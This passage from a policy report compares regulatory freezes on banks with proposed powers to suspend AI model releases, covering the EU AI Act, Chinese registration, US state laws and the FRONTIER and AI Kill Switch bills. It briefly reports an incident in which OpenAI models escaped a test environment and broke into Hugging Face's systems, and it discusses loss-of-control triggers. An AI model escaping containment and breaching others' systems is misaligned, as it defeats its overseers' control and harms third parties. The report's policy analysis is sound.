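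A bank's capital level also says little about many other dangers. DBS, a Singaporean bank whose digital services failed repeatedly in 2023, reported core capital equal to 17.0% of its risk-weighted assets for 2024, when its regulator required 9.2%. A ban triggered by low capital would not have applied to DBS. An examiner can catch this sort of problem, but the bank then depends on the examiner's opinion of when the problem is solved.

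### HDFC Bank's two-step return

According to BOOM, the mobile app of HDFC Bank, India's largest private lender, failed for a week in December 2018 after the bank introduced new features, and the bank had a two-day outage a year later. On 21 November 2020 a power failure at its main data centre interrupted internet banking and payments. The Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the country's central bank and bank regulator, issued an order on 2 December.

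BloombergQuint's *RBI Bars HDFC Bank From Digital Launches, Sourcing New Credit Card Customers* reports that HDFC Bank had to stop all launches under Digital 2.0, its programme of new digital services. It also had to stop launching other applications meant to bring in business and stop signing up new credit-card customers. The bank's board had to examine the lapses and determine who was responsible.

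Existing customers kept their cards and their online banking. HDFC Bank had issued about 15 million credit cards, roughly a quarter of India's total. Cancelling them would have hurt its customers far more than the outages had.

Onmanorama (2020) reports that HDFC Bank told investors the RBI would consider lifting the measures after "satisfactory compliance with the major critical observations" it had made. The bank presumably had the full list of these observations, which was not public. Telangana Today's *RBI appoints external IT firm for special audit* (2021) reports that in early February 2021 the RBI appointed an outside firm to audit the bank's entire IT infrastructure. Because the RBI chose the auditor, it was harder for the bank to get a lenient one.

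Retail Banker International reported at the time that HDFC Bank expected to carry out its repair plan in about three months, but it took more than eight months for the RBI to ease any of the restrictions. HDFC Bank's *Intimation under Regulation 30 of SEBI (Listing Obligations and Disclosure Requirements) Regulations* (2021), a stock-exchange filing, announced that the RBI had allowed new credit cards again in a letter of 17 August 2021. The RBI lifted the ban on Digital 2.0 launches in a further letter of 11 March 2022, according to HDFC Bank's *RBI lifts restrictions on Digital 2.0*.

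Neither announcement explains why the RBI allowed cards first. A likely reason is that issuing more cards of an existing kind mainly adds customers to a system, while launching new services means changing the software, which is riskier. Allowing cards first would have let the RBI see how the bank's systems coped before it allowed new services.

S&P Global reports that HDFC Bank's share of the card market fell under the ban, and that the bank planned to issue 500,000 new cards a month from February 2022 to win the share back. A year at that rate would equal 40% of the cards it had before the ban. Ordinary customers who wanted a credit card in 2021 could get one from another bank, so the ban mostly hurt HDFC Bank, the company that had to make the repairs.

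### A fuller explanation for Kotak Mahindra Bank

The Reserve Bank of India (RBI) gave much more detailed public reasons when it restricted another large private lender, Kotak Mahindra Bank, on 24 April 2024. Its *Supervisory Action against Kotak Mahindra Bank Limited under Section 35A* (2024) describes two years of failed attempts to get the bank to improve. Examinations for 2022 and 2023 had found serious deficiencies in how the bank updated software, controlled access to its systems, protected data and prepared for disasters. The RBI gave the bank corrective action plans for both years, but later found that its reports of compliance were "inadequate, incorrect or not sustained".

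Kotak had also suffered frequent outages, most recently nine days before the order, and the fast growth of its digital transactions was putting more load on weak systems. The RBI barred the bank from signing up new customers online or through its mobile app and from issuing new credit cards. Existing customers, including cardholders, kept their services, and Kotak could still sign up new customers at its branches.

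To get the restrictions reviewed, Kotak had to commission a comprehensive external audit with the RBI's prior approval. It then had to fix, to the RBI's satisfaction, every deficiency found by the auditor or the RBI's inspectors. This condition was stricter than HDFC Bank's, which covered only the major critical observations. But the RBI still had to judge whether the fixes were satisfactory, and the order set no deadline for that decision.

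The Reserve Bank of India (RBI) lifted both restrictions on 12 February 2025. Its *Removal of Supervisory Restrictions* (2025) attributes the decision to the bank's submissions and repairs, which the outside audit had helped to validate. The RBI sent the details only to the bank. Outsiders can read exactly why the freeze began, but they have to take the regulator's word that the problems are over.

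The auditor, Grant Thornton Bharat, was there to identify and fix gaps in the bank's systems, according to Outlook Business' *Kotak Mahindra's Curbs Lifted*. An auditor that helps make fixes is a less independent judge of whether they worked. This matters less here because the RBI had done its own inspection of the bank and knew what to look for.

The RBI doesn't always protect existing customers in this way. In 2024 it barred Paytm Payments Bank from accepting new deposits or conducting credit transactions because of persistent non-compliance, Outlook Business reports. A ban on new deposits also stops existing customers from adding money to their accounts.

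### The six-month pause at DBS

DBS, the largest bank in Singapore, had at least five disruptions to its digital services between March and October 2023. After the first, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, told it to commission an independent review. The bank hired the consulting firm Accenture, which finished the review in August. According to DBS (2023), Accenture found weaknesses in four areas, including how the bank handled incidents and managed changes to its systems.

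After two outages in the spring, MAS made DBS multiply its measure of operational risk by 1.8 when calculating how much capital it needed. Together with an earlier charge from 2022, this required the bank to hold about S$1.6 billion in additional capital, Fintech News Singapore reports. The bank's services failed again in September and October.

On 1 November 2023 MAS imposed a six-month pause on DBS Bank. FX News Group's *MAS orders DBS Bank to pause non-essential activities for six months* reports that DBS had to suspend all changes to its IT systems except those for security, regulatory compliance and risk management. MAS would not approve acquisitions of new businesses during the pause. According to Finextra, Ho Hern Shin, a deputy managing director at MAS, said the pause would give the bank space to do the necessary work.

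Customers kept their existing services, and MAS forbade DBS to reduce its network of branches and cash machines. If the apps failed again, people would still have another way to get their money. This part of the order would last until MAS was satisfied with the progress of the repairs.

In India, the outside audits came after the orders, and the banks needed them to get the restrictions lifted. DBS had its audit before MAS imposed the pause, so MAS already knew what was wrong and could exempt the work the bank most needed to do.

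Singapore's rules also set a numerical standard for reliability, allowing each critical banking system no more than four hours of unplanned downtime in any 12 months. But the rules do not appear to impose a pause automatically when a system exceeds that limit, so MAS still had to decide whether the record was bad enough. It justified the pause by citing repeated and prolonged disruptions and the weaknesses found in the review.

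DBS also set its own targets, promising that customers would be completely unable to use certain services, such as domestic payments, for no more than 1.5 hours a month on average. That amounts to 18 hours a year, but it isn't directly comparable with the official limit of four hours, which applies to each system separately, because one service can depend on several systems.

The pause ended on schedule on 30 April 2024, although the repairs were unfinished. MAS could have extended it but decided that DBS had made "substantive progress", according to Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Will Not Extend Six-Month Pause* (2024). DBS had expected its structural repairs to take 12 to 24 months, so MAS must have known from the start that a six-month pause would probably end before they were finished. DBS (2024) promised to stay focused on reliability as it resumed changes and acquisitions.

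DBS's services failed again two days after the pause ended. An MAS spokesperson acknowledged in Singapore Law Watch's *MAS to ensure DBS identifies root cause of recent disruptions* that the repair plan was still under way. New projects had had little time to cause trouble, so the failure more likely came from weaknesses that already existed during the pause. The failure doesn't prove that MAS should have extended the pause, because stopping new projects would not have removed those weaknesses.

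MAS kept the capital multiplier in place when it ended the pause, so DBS could return to ordinary business but still had a financial reason to finish the repairs. MAS will remove the multiplier only when DBS has shown that it can keep its services running and deal with disruptions effectively. The multiplier still appears in the bank's capital figures for 2025.

The lengths of the restrictions are easier to compare side by side:

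| Restriction | In force | Length | Condition for ending it |
|---|---|---|---|
| HDFC Bank, new credit cards | 2 December 2020 to 17 August 2021 | 258 days | Satisfactory compliance with the RBI's major critical observations |
| HDFC Bank, new digital services | 2 December 2020 to 11 March 2022 | 464 days | The same |
| Kotak, new cards and online sign-ups | 24 April 2024 to 12 February 2025 | 294 days | An outside audit and repair of every deficiency |
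| DBS, acquisitions and non-essential IT changes | 1 November 2023 to 30 April 2024 | 182 days | Six months, unless MAS extended the pause |

The restriction on DBS was the shortest and the only one with an end date. The date helped the bank plan and forced MAS to make a decision instead of letting the pause continue by default. But MAS had to accept progress on repairs, whereas the RBI could wait until they were finished.

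### The FDIC's pause letters on crypto

Crypto-assets are digital assets, such as bitcoin, that rely on cryptography. Between March 2022 and May 2023, the FDIC sent 25 letters to 24 institutions that had started or were planning crypto-asset activities. It asked them to pause their plans or not to expand existing activities, and to provide more information. The letters were requests, so they were not a freeze in the strict sense.

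On 7 April 2022, after the first letters had gone out, the FDIC published a notice asking all the banks it supervised to report any current or planned crypto activities. It promised feedback "in a timely manner". By January 2023 it knew of 96 banks that were interested in crypto or already involved.

*FDIC Strategies Related to Crypto-Asset Risks* (2023), a review by the FDIC's inspector general, found that the agency had set no expected timeframe for replying to banks that received a pause letter. It also had not described what would count as the end of its review. A bank that supplied everything the FDIC had asked for could not tell whether it was waiting for a decision or had in effect been turned down.

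The inspector general also found that the agency had not completed an assessment of how serious the risks were, and recommended a timetable for the assessment and a clearer process for giving banks feedback. The FDIC accepted both recommendations and planned to carry them out by 30 January 2024.

The FDIC had the number of banks still awaiting feedback blacked out in the published report. But bankregblog's *FDIC IG Report Provides New Details on FDIC's Approach to Crypto* points to a passage showing that, as of August 2023, some recipients had received no feedback. Others had abandoned their crypto plans or were no longer under FDIC supervision.

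The supervisors had reasons for caution. The total value of crypto-assets fell from $3 trillion in November 2021 to $1.2 trillion in April 2023. Crypto companies also lent to and invested in one another, so the failure of one could spread to others and to the banks that served them. One crypto company falsely told customers for more than a year that the FDIC insured their money, and it filed for bankruptcy in 2022.

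A bank that never bought crypto-assets could still be exposed to them through its deposits. The FDIC's *2024 Risk Review* (2024) warns that the size and timing of crypto companies' deposits and withdrawals can be unpredictable. Some banks also held reserves for stablecoins, cryptocurrencies designed to keep a steady value. If holders rushed to cash in their coins, the issuer might have to withdraw those reserves immediately.

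These dangers could justify a delay while the FDIC learned how each bank planned to manage them, but they don't explain why it left banks without an answer. An agency that needs more time can set a date for its next decision, as MAS did with DBS, and postpone it if necessary.

The letters became public after a lawsuit over the release of records. Grewal (2025), the chief legal officer of the crypto exchange Coinbase, cited the lawsuit in testimony to Congress. On 5 February 2025, two days before a court deadline, the FDIC released 175 more documents. Of these, 64 involved the 24 banks that had received pause letters and 111 involved other institutions (FDIC, 2025), so the agency's dealings with banks over crypto had gone well beyond the letters.

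Travis Hill, then the FDIC's acting chairman, wrote that banks' requests had "almost universally met with resistance". He described repeated demands for information, months of silence and instructions from supervisors to stop. He concluded that the vast majority of banks "simply stopped trying" as a result. Hill had criticised the policy before he took over, and his account served to justify changing it. But the inspector general had already reported the same lack of deadlines while the previous leadership was in office.

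Hill announced that the FDIC would replace its 2022 notice and give banks a way to enter the crypto business safely. The following month, the FDIC rescinded the notice and confirmed that banks could take up legally permitted crypto activities without its prior approval. The new policy removed the uncertainty, but the FDIC gave up the early warning it had wanted from banks' notifications.

Few banks want to defy the agency that examines them and rates their management, though in principle a bank could have ignored a pause letter, just as Sarepta could have kept shipping Elevidys after the FDA asked it to stop. The informal approach also made it harder for a bank to challenge a pause in court, because the FDIC had issued no formal order. Kotak faced a tougher regulator, but it could read the charges against it and knew it needed an audit.

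### Risks that remain in the existing service

A ban on new business reduces the risks that come from growth or change. The RBI's order against Kotak limited the number of new customers on systems that were already struggling. The DBS pause reduced the number of software changes, which can cause failures, as HDFC Bank's release of new features apparently did in 2018. In each case the regulator left the existing system running, so its customers remained exposed to any faults it already had.

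Letting existing services continue is acceptable when a failure means a day without mobile banking. It would not have worked for the Boeing 737 MAX, because if the FAA had only stopped deliveries after the Lion Air crash, about 240 aircraft would have kept flying with the same faulty software. When each use of a product can kill people, the regulator has to stop existing use as well, or find another safeguard that works immediately.

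Regulators also have to decide what counts as new. A complete ban on software changes at DBS would have blocked security updates and repairs, so MAS exempted both. The RBI instead banned new applications that would generate business for HDFC Bank, which left the bank free to improve its existing ones. Either rule can lead to disputes over borderline cases. For example, a bank might describe a new product as a security improvement, and the regulator would need enough technical knowledge to recognize that it wasn't one.

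How much a ban harms the public depends partly on how many companies the regulator restricts at once. HDFC Bank's would-be customers could tolerate a long ban because they could go to its competitors. The FDIC sent its letters to two dozen institutions, and the country's two other main bank regulators had also asked their banks to report crypto activities. Customers who wanted crypto services from a bank had fewer banks to choose from, and some may have used crypto companies that no bank regulator supervised.

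## Legal powers and proposals to forbid an AI release

The FDIC's pause letters on crypto worked because few banks wanted to defy their supervisor. American AI developers have no such supervisor, but they also held back products in 2026 when officials asked. As of December 2026, Congress has given no agency a power designed to forbid the release of an AI model. The European Commission has had such a power since August 2026, and Chinese regulators can keep a chatbot from the public by declining to register it.

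### The European Commission's power over general-purpose models

The EU AI Act lets a developer release a general-purpose model without prior approval. The developer must document the model and, if it is among the most capable, assess and reduce its "systemic risks" (large-scale dangers to health, safety or society). The developer must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the Act's computing threshold, so officials may learn of a powerful model before its launch.

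Under Article 93, the Commission may, where "necessary and appropriate", ask a provider to comply with its duties under the Act, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before asking a provider to reduce a risk, the Commission must have evaluated the model and found a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk. The article sets no such condition for restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model. Read literally, it could allow the Commission to request the harshest measure on less evidence than a milder one needs. A court would probably expect strong evidence anyway, because EU law requires official measures to be proportionate.

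A case might begin with an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission can then demand documents and test the model, with access to its source code if necessary. Before requesting a measure, it may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the case.

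The power is stronger than the word "request" suggests, because a provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Sarepta faced no such penalty when it rejected the FDA's request to stop shipping Elevidys. But Article 93 doesn't expressly let the Commission switch off a model if the provider chooses to pay the fine rather than comply. It also sets no maximum length for a restriction and no test for lifting one.

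These enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties they enforce. For models already on the market in August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

### Registration before launch in China

China comes closest to requiring approval before release. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. In practice, companies wait for the regulator to register a chatbot before they open it to the public, so officials can stop a launch by withholding registration, without issuing a ban.

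The assessment mostly covers content. Providers must uphold "core socialist values", keep out material that the state considers subversive, and respect privacy and intellectual property. A model could meet these requirements and still help an attacker find software vulnerabilities, which was the American government's concern in June. The measures also exempt research and in-house use that does not serve the Chinese public, so a developer can train and use a dangerous model internally without registering it as a public service.

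### State laws built on disclosure

California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier models. The laws rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison by the think tank AEI.

California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, issue a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. But the law gives state officials no power to stop a release they consider dangerous if the developer has met these requirements.

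New York's legislature at first went further. The RAISE Act it passed in June 2025 barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if this would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to amendments that dropped the ban and brought the law close to California's. Even the original ban differed from a freeze, because the developer would have judged the risk itself and the attorney general could have sued if the developer judged it wrongly.

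On 18 November 2026, California released recommendations that would allow emergency shutdowns, according to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*. The state legislature would still have to turn them into law, and Congress might override that law.

### Requests and pledges in Washington

President Trump nearly abandoned the June executive order on voluntary testing. Loring, Lee and colleagues (2026) recount in *Oversight by Invitation* that he called off the signing of an earlier draft by phone, hours before the ceremony. He said the next morning that such an order "gets in the way" of staying ahead of China. According to CyberScoop, the draft would have given the government 90 days of access to new models, and David Sacks and people in the industry lobbied against it as too burdensome. Sacks called the cut to a maximum of 30 days "a game changer" because developers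 could take part without delaying their releases.

The order that Trump signed on 2 June requires agencies to design a testing scheme but requires nothing of developers. Its disclaimer about mandatory licensing applies only to the section on frontier models, and a later clause in the Federal Register text preserves the powers that agencies have under other laws. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used one of those powers, export control, against Anthropic.

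Officials approached OpenAI while Anthropic's models were still offline. On 24 June OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government wanted GPT-5.6 to go to a short list of trusted partners first, and would be "approving access customer by customer" during the preview. Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, traces the request to two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, and describes it as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. OpenAI had no legal duty to agree, but it had just seen the government shut off a competitor's models within a day, so it had good reason to think refusing could lead to an order.

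In July the White House began to take over the choice of early users, according to a CNBC report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Until then, Anthropic and OpenAI had picked the partners for their own cybersecurity programmes. An unnamed source told CNBC that the government would now have to explicitly approve each partner in such rollouts. The White House denied giving approvals, and an official said that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies". The denial is accurate about the law, but as a description of practice it is hard to reconcile with what Altman told his staff three weeks earlier.

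On 4 August the White House presented its finished testing framework to the leading developers, which agreed to it. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the government is withholding the capability thresholds, the models covered and the list of trusted partners. Smaller developers have objected. A company that was not at the meeting cannot check whether its next model will be covered or what officials would want from it.

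On 29 September, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA made a broader promise by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Each company should monitor its models for dangerous capabilities, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor to assess the controls, and have independent board members oversee all of this. The accord gives nobody outside the company the power to stop a model. An auditor who found a serious defect would report it to the board, which could release the model anyway. The signatories accept that it may eventually make sense to write the measures into law, but Trump told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

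| Measure | What it asks of a developer | Penalty for refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, 2 June | Optional access for government testers, up to 30 days before release to other partners | None |
| Request to OpenAI, June | A first release only to customers that officials approve | None in law, though the government could try an export control |
| Testing framework, August | Participation in reviews, on terms the government has not published | None in law |
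| Accord, 29 September | Internal controls, outside audits and board oversight | None in law |

In September a coalition of safety and consumer groups told Senate leaders that such agreements would fall short without binding federal standards. In their letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), the groups asked for mandatory independent audits and government-set standards, and urged Congress to leave states free to go further.

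### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

The most fully drafted proposal for a power to stop a model is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, and its original cosponsors include Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat.

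A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving someone help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. The risk is imminent if it is "present or impending".

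This wording does not specify whether the harm itself must be imminent or only the risk of it. If the harm must be imminent, the Secretary could act only when an attack or accident is near. If only the risk must be, he could act as soon as a dangerous model was about to go on sale, even if nobody expected an attack for a year. A court might accept either reading, but the Secretary could use the power much more often under the second.

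The Secretary would have to consult a new Under Secretary for AI Security but would not need that official's agreement. Outside auditors could also start the process. Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed auditor. An auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. The emergency power would apply to every developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, whatever its revenue.

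The Secretary could forbid training or use inside the company as well as release. Unless he decided otherwise, an order would also cover altered copies of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. He could also narrow an order, for example by banning one kind of use or allowing access only with specified safeguards. In June, the Commerce Department had instead based its restriction on users' nationality, which Anthropic could not check.

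Before acting, the Secretary would normally have to notify the developer and give it a chance to respond and fix the problem. The Secretary could skip this step if the danger was too imminent, but would have to explain why in writing. A provisional order would need only a preliminary judgement and would last up to 45 days. A final order would need a written finding with its factual basis and would last up to 90 days. The Secretary could renew a final order any number of times, with a new finding each time.

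If the Secretary serves a provisional order on day 0, the developer has until day 10 to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must hold the hearing and decide within 30 days of the request. If the developer waits until day 10 and the Secretary takes the full 30 days, the decision comes on day 40, leaving five days to issue a final order. That order could last until day 135, or until day 225 if renewed once. If the developer instead asks for a hearing on day 1, the decision is due by day 31, and the provisional order would lapse by day 38 unless a final order had replaced it.

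Every order, including a provisional one, would have to state the criteria for lifting it and describe any repair that could remove the danger. The Secretary would have to lift the order once the developer met the criteria, or if the model would no longer present an imminent catastrophic risk without it. The developer could apply at any time to have the order lifted and would get an answer within 14 days. The FDA has longer, 30 days, to answer a sponsor's complete response to a clinical hold.

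The sponsors are less demanding about technical evidence. Before issuing a final order, the Secretary would have to prepare a technical assessment only if he had already published methods for making one, so he could avoid the duty by not publishing any. A provisional order would never require an assessment.

Anyone who broke an order that applied to them would face a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day for each violation. A deliberate violation could bring up to 10 years in prison.

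### Applying the bill to the June order

If the bill had been law on 12 June, Secretary Lutnick would have had to state in the order what would end it. Anthropic instead got that information piecemeal over the following weeks. He would also have had to describe the dangerous behaviour "with reasonable particularity" and send Congress the order within three days.

Amazon's finding probably would not have justified an order. The government would have had to show a risk of mass casualties or damage above $1 billion, but the published evidence concerns a few software vulnerabilities and one demonstration of an exploit.

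The bill also leaves the main technical dispute of June unresolved. Anthropic argued that rival models could do the same thing. The bill defines a weapons risk as help "that is not publicly available", which seems to favour Anthropic, since anyone could use the rival models. But it also excludes information that people can already find in sources "other than a foundation model" (a general-purpose AI model), and a developer could not use that exclusion by showing that a competitor's chatbot gives the same answer. The government would probably argue that the exclusion shows what Congress meant.

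An 18-day freeze would also have ended before any court could review it on ordinary grounds, because the bill would allow only constitutional claims while a provisional order was in force. The 45 days would have run to 27 July, but the Commerce Department lifted its controls on 30 June. The public might not have seen the order either, because the bill would require the Secretary to publish final orders but not provisional ones.

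The sponsors evidently had the June episode in mind when they made section 8 the "exclusive means" of restricting a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. No official, including the President, could use another law for that purpose, and a developer could sue over any attempt. The clause would cover any action with the "purpose or effect" of limiting a model, which might include informal requests like the one to OpenAI. But it would apply only when officials cite an imminent catastrophic risk as their reason. Lutnick cited the danger that foreign military intelligence would use Anthropic's models. A future Secretary could give the same reason and argue that the export laws remained available.

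### Rival bills in Congress

On the day Obernolte introduced his bill, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Their bill followed an incident OpenAI had disclosed that week, in which its models escaped their test environment during a test of hacking ability and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. One of the models had not yet been released, so a ban on its release would not have prevented the break-in.

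A bill from Lieu and Moran would require developers of the most advanced models to keep a working "kill switch" that can slow, suspend or shut down the models. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in emergencies, including a loss of control. It would consult the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). Penalties could reach $2 million a day for lacking a kill switch and $20 million a day for ignoring a shutdown order, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

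The bill would have the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency decide by regulation which companies, models and incidents the law covers. The agency could then update the rules as models change, but the bill doesn't specify how serious an incident would have to be for the law to apply. The requirement to keep a switch also suits hosted models far better than published weights, which nobody can withdraw after release.

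In the Senate, Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a broader bill. It would create a duty of care requiring developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain unsafe models, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court. Stan relies on a Reuters report whose sources were two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person close to the talks. When Reuters published the report in September, the negotiators had not published a text and were still discussing how much power the government should hold. They also disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts. Cruz emphasised biological and nuclear threats.

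The courts would have a larger role under the Senate plan if a company could sue as soon as the government blocked its model. Under the FRONTIER Act, most challenges would have to wait until the Secretary issued a final order.

| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Imminent catastrophic risk | Secretary of Commerce | Bill introduced on 23 July |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Emergencies such as loss of control, with details left to regulation | Department of Homeland Security | Bill introduced on 23 July |
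| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar draft | A model judged unsafe, among those with the most advanced capabilities | The federal government, with the extent of its power unsettled | Under negotiation in September |

Another House proposal is at an earlier stage. On 19 November, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of their SAFE AI Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) presents the plan as bipartisan. Congress cannot enact it until someone drafts the clauses.

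None of these proposals had become law by late November. Kelley (2026) reports in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Suhas Subramanyam, a cosponsor of the act, had hoped for a committee vote in September and wanted to add rules on containing models during tests. Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

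The sponsors also have to settle a dispute about overriding state laws. An earlier draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called overriding state laws a "generational mistake" that would turn a floor into a ceiling, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The July bill narrowed the override to transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, but dropped the three-year limit. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets of the override. The bill would also bar states from addressing catastrophic risks by requiring outside approval before a model's release. California could therefore lose its disclosure law and be unable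 to replace it with a licensing scheme.

### Testing without a veto

Congress could also require testing before release without letting the testers block the release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews one such framework. CAISI would have to evaluate each frontier model before launch, but the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline.

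Unlike the FDA, which can put a new drug trial on hold during its 30-day review, CAISI could only report what it found. The institute also points out that, with a deadline, how well the requirement works would depend on CAISI's staffing. If several developers launched models in the same month, some might go on sale before CAISI had finished testing them. The institute suggests that because there are only about five leading developers, government testers might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

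A test could still affect a release even if the tester had no veto. A developer that released a model after a bad test result would struggle to claim later that it had not known of the danger, and the institute thinks legal liability for severe harm would give the other duties force. But liability works only if the developer still exists and can pay damages, and if a court can trace the harm to the model. It is also better at deterring a careless release than at stopping one already under way.

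### Anthropic's proposals for a power to block

Anthropic has asked for a statutory power to stop models, even though it lost 18 days of sales to the June order. It wants the use of that power to require a fair and open procedure and technical evidence. These conditions are also the main protection against political misuse, because an official who must publish technical reasons will find it harder to punish a company for an unrelated quarrel.

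Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in November in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the laboratories and a government power to block risky training. He also proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build its successor. He opposes a general pause. With a power to block training, officials could act before anyone could steal a model's weights or misuse it inside the company, but they would have to judge the danger of a model that does not yet exist.

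Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. The term describes companies bending regulation to their own advantage, often by supporting rules that rivals can't afford to follow. Anthropic could gain from such rules because it already employs large safety teams and works with government testers, while a new competitor would have to build all this from nothing.

The strength of the objection depends on how Congress writes the law. The FRONTIER Act's most costly duties fall on companies with billions in revenue, including Anthropic, and exclude most challengers. The government's unpublished testing framework is more vulnerable to the objection, because the leading developers attended the meeting where officials presented it and smaller ones did not. Voluntary cooperation, the alternative Sacks prefers, does not prevent large companies from gaining an advantage through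 their access to officials.

### The case against any power to block

Opponents' most immediate concern is competition with China. On 17 July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which CNBC reported had largely caught up with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. "This is how you lose the AI race," Sacks wrote, warning that other countries would not follow American rules. Kimi K3 appeared 38 days after Fable 5, and a single provisional order under the FRONTIER Act could last 45 days, longer than that lead. An order may also do little for safety if users can switch to a comparable model from a foreign company whose releases the government cannot forbid.

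This argument is strong when the danger is what people might do with a model, but much weaker when a model acts dangerously on its own, as OpenAI's did in July. Stopping that model would have protected Hugging Face even if every competitor had an equally capable one.

A wrongful order also does harm that is hard to undo. Customers who lose a tool overnight may not come back, and some use these models to defend hospitals and power grids. Developers would have to plan every launch around the possibility of a shutdown. Unlike a drug, a frontier model may be out of date within months, so a 90-day order could destroy much of its commercial value even if the government later admitted a mistake. In his executive order, Trump makes the same point more generally, promising not to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation".

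Many people who worry about AI also distrust the officials who would hold the power to forbid a release. The President can fire the Secretary of Commerce, who under the FRONTIER Act could overrule the Under Secretary for AI Security. A president who disliked a company's politics could ask for a finding of imminent risk, classify the sensitive evidence and keep the model offline for weeks before a judge saw the case. The Commerce Department's order against Anthropic, which came during the company's fight with the Pentagon, shows why people suspect this, even if they were wrong in that case.

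Refusing to pass a new law would not remove the government's power to block a release. The Commerce Department has already used export rules against two models and reserved the right to do so again. Opponents who fear political misuse would also have to restrict these existing export powers. The FRONTIER Act's exclusive-means clause restricts them more than present law does, although opponents would want to close its gap for orders based on foreign intelligence threats.

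Another objection is that officials may not recognise an imminent catastrophe. Bureau of AI, which writes for risk managers, warns that the current proposals leave triggers undefined and shutdown procedures untested. Officials would hurt a company if they acted on a false alarm, and would leave the public exposed if they were too cautious about using the power. The FRONTIER Act does not require published test methods or regular drills, but Congress could reduce the problem by requiring both before the first emergency.

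Finally, a power to block releases could make developers less candid. Under the FRONTIER Act, they would have to report critical safety incidents to the same department that could shut down their models. A company that found an ambiguous warning sign might avoid investigating it, because it would have to report a clear result to the government. Fines of up to $1 million a day would discourage companies from hiding known incidents but would do little to make them look for new ones. Aviation, drug and banking regulators face the same difficulty and rely partly on inspectors who can find problems themselves. The FRONTIER Act would give licensed auditors a similar role at the largest developers, where they could see unredacted records at any time.

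## How freezes are challenged

Regulators, not courts, lifted the freezes described so far, usually after the company had made repairs or reached an agreement with the regulator. But companies, customers and passengers have sued, appealed within agencies, demanded records and turned to legislators. Some got a fuller explanation or a quicker decision, and foreign airlines once won a ruling that a freeze had been illegal from the start.

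### A drug company's lawsuit over animal tests

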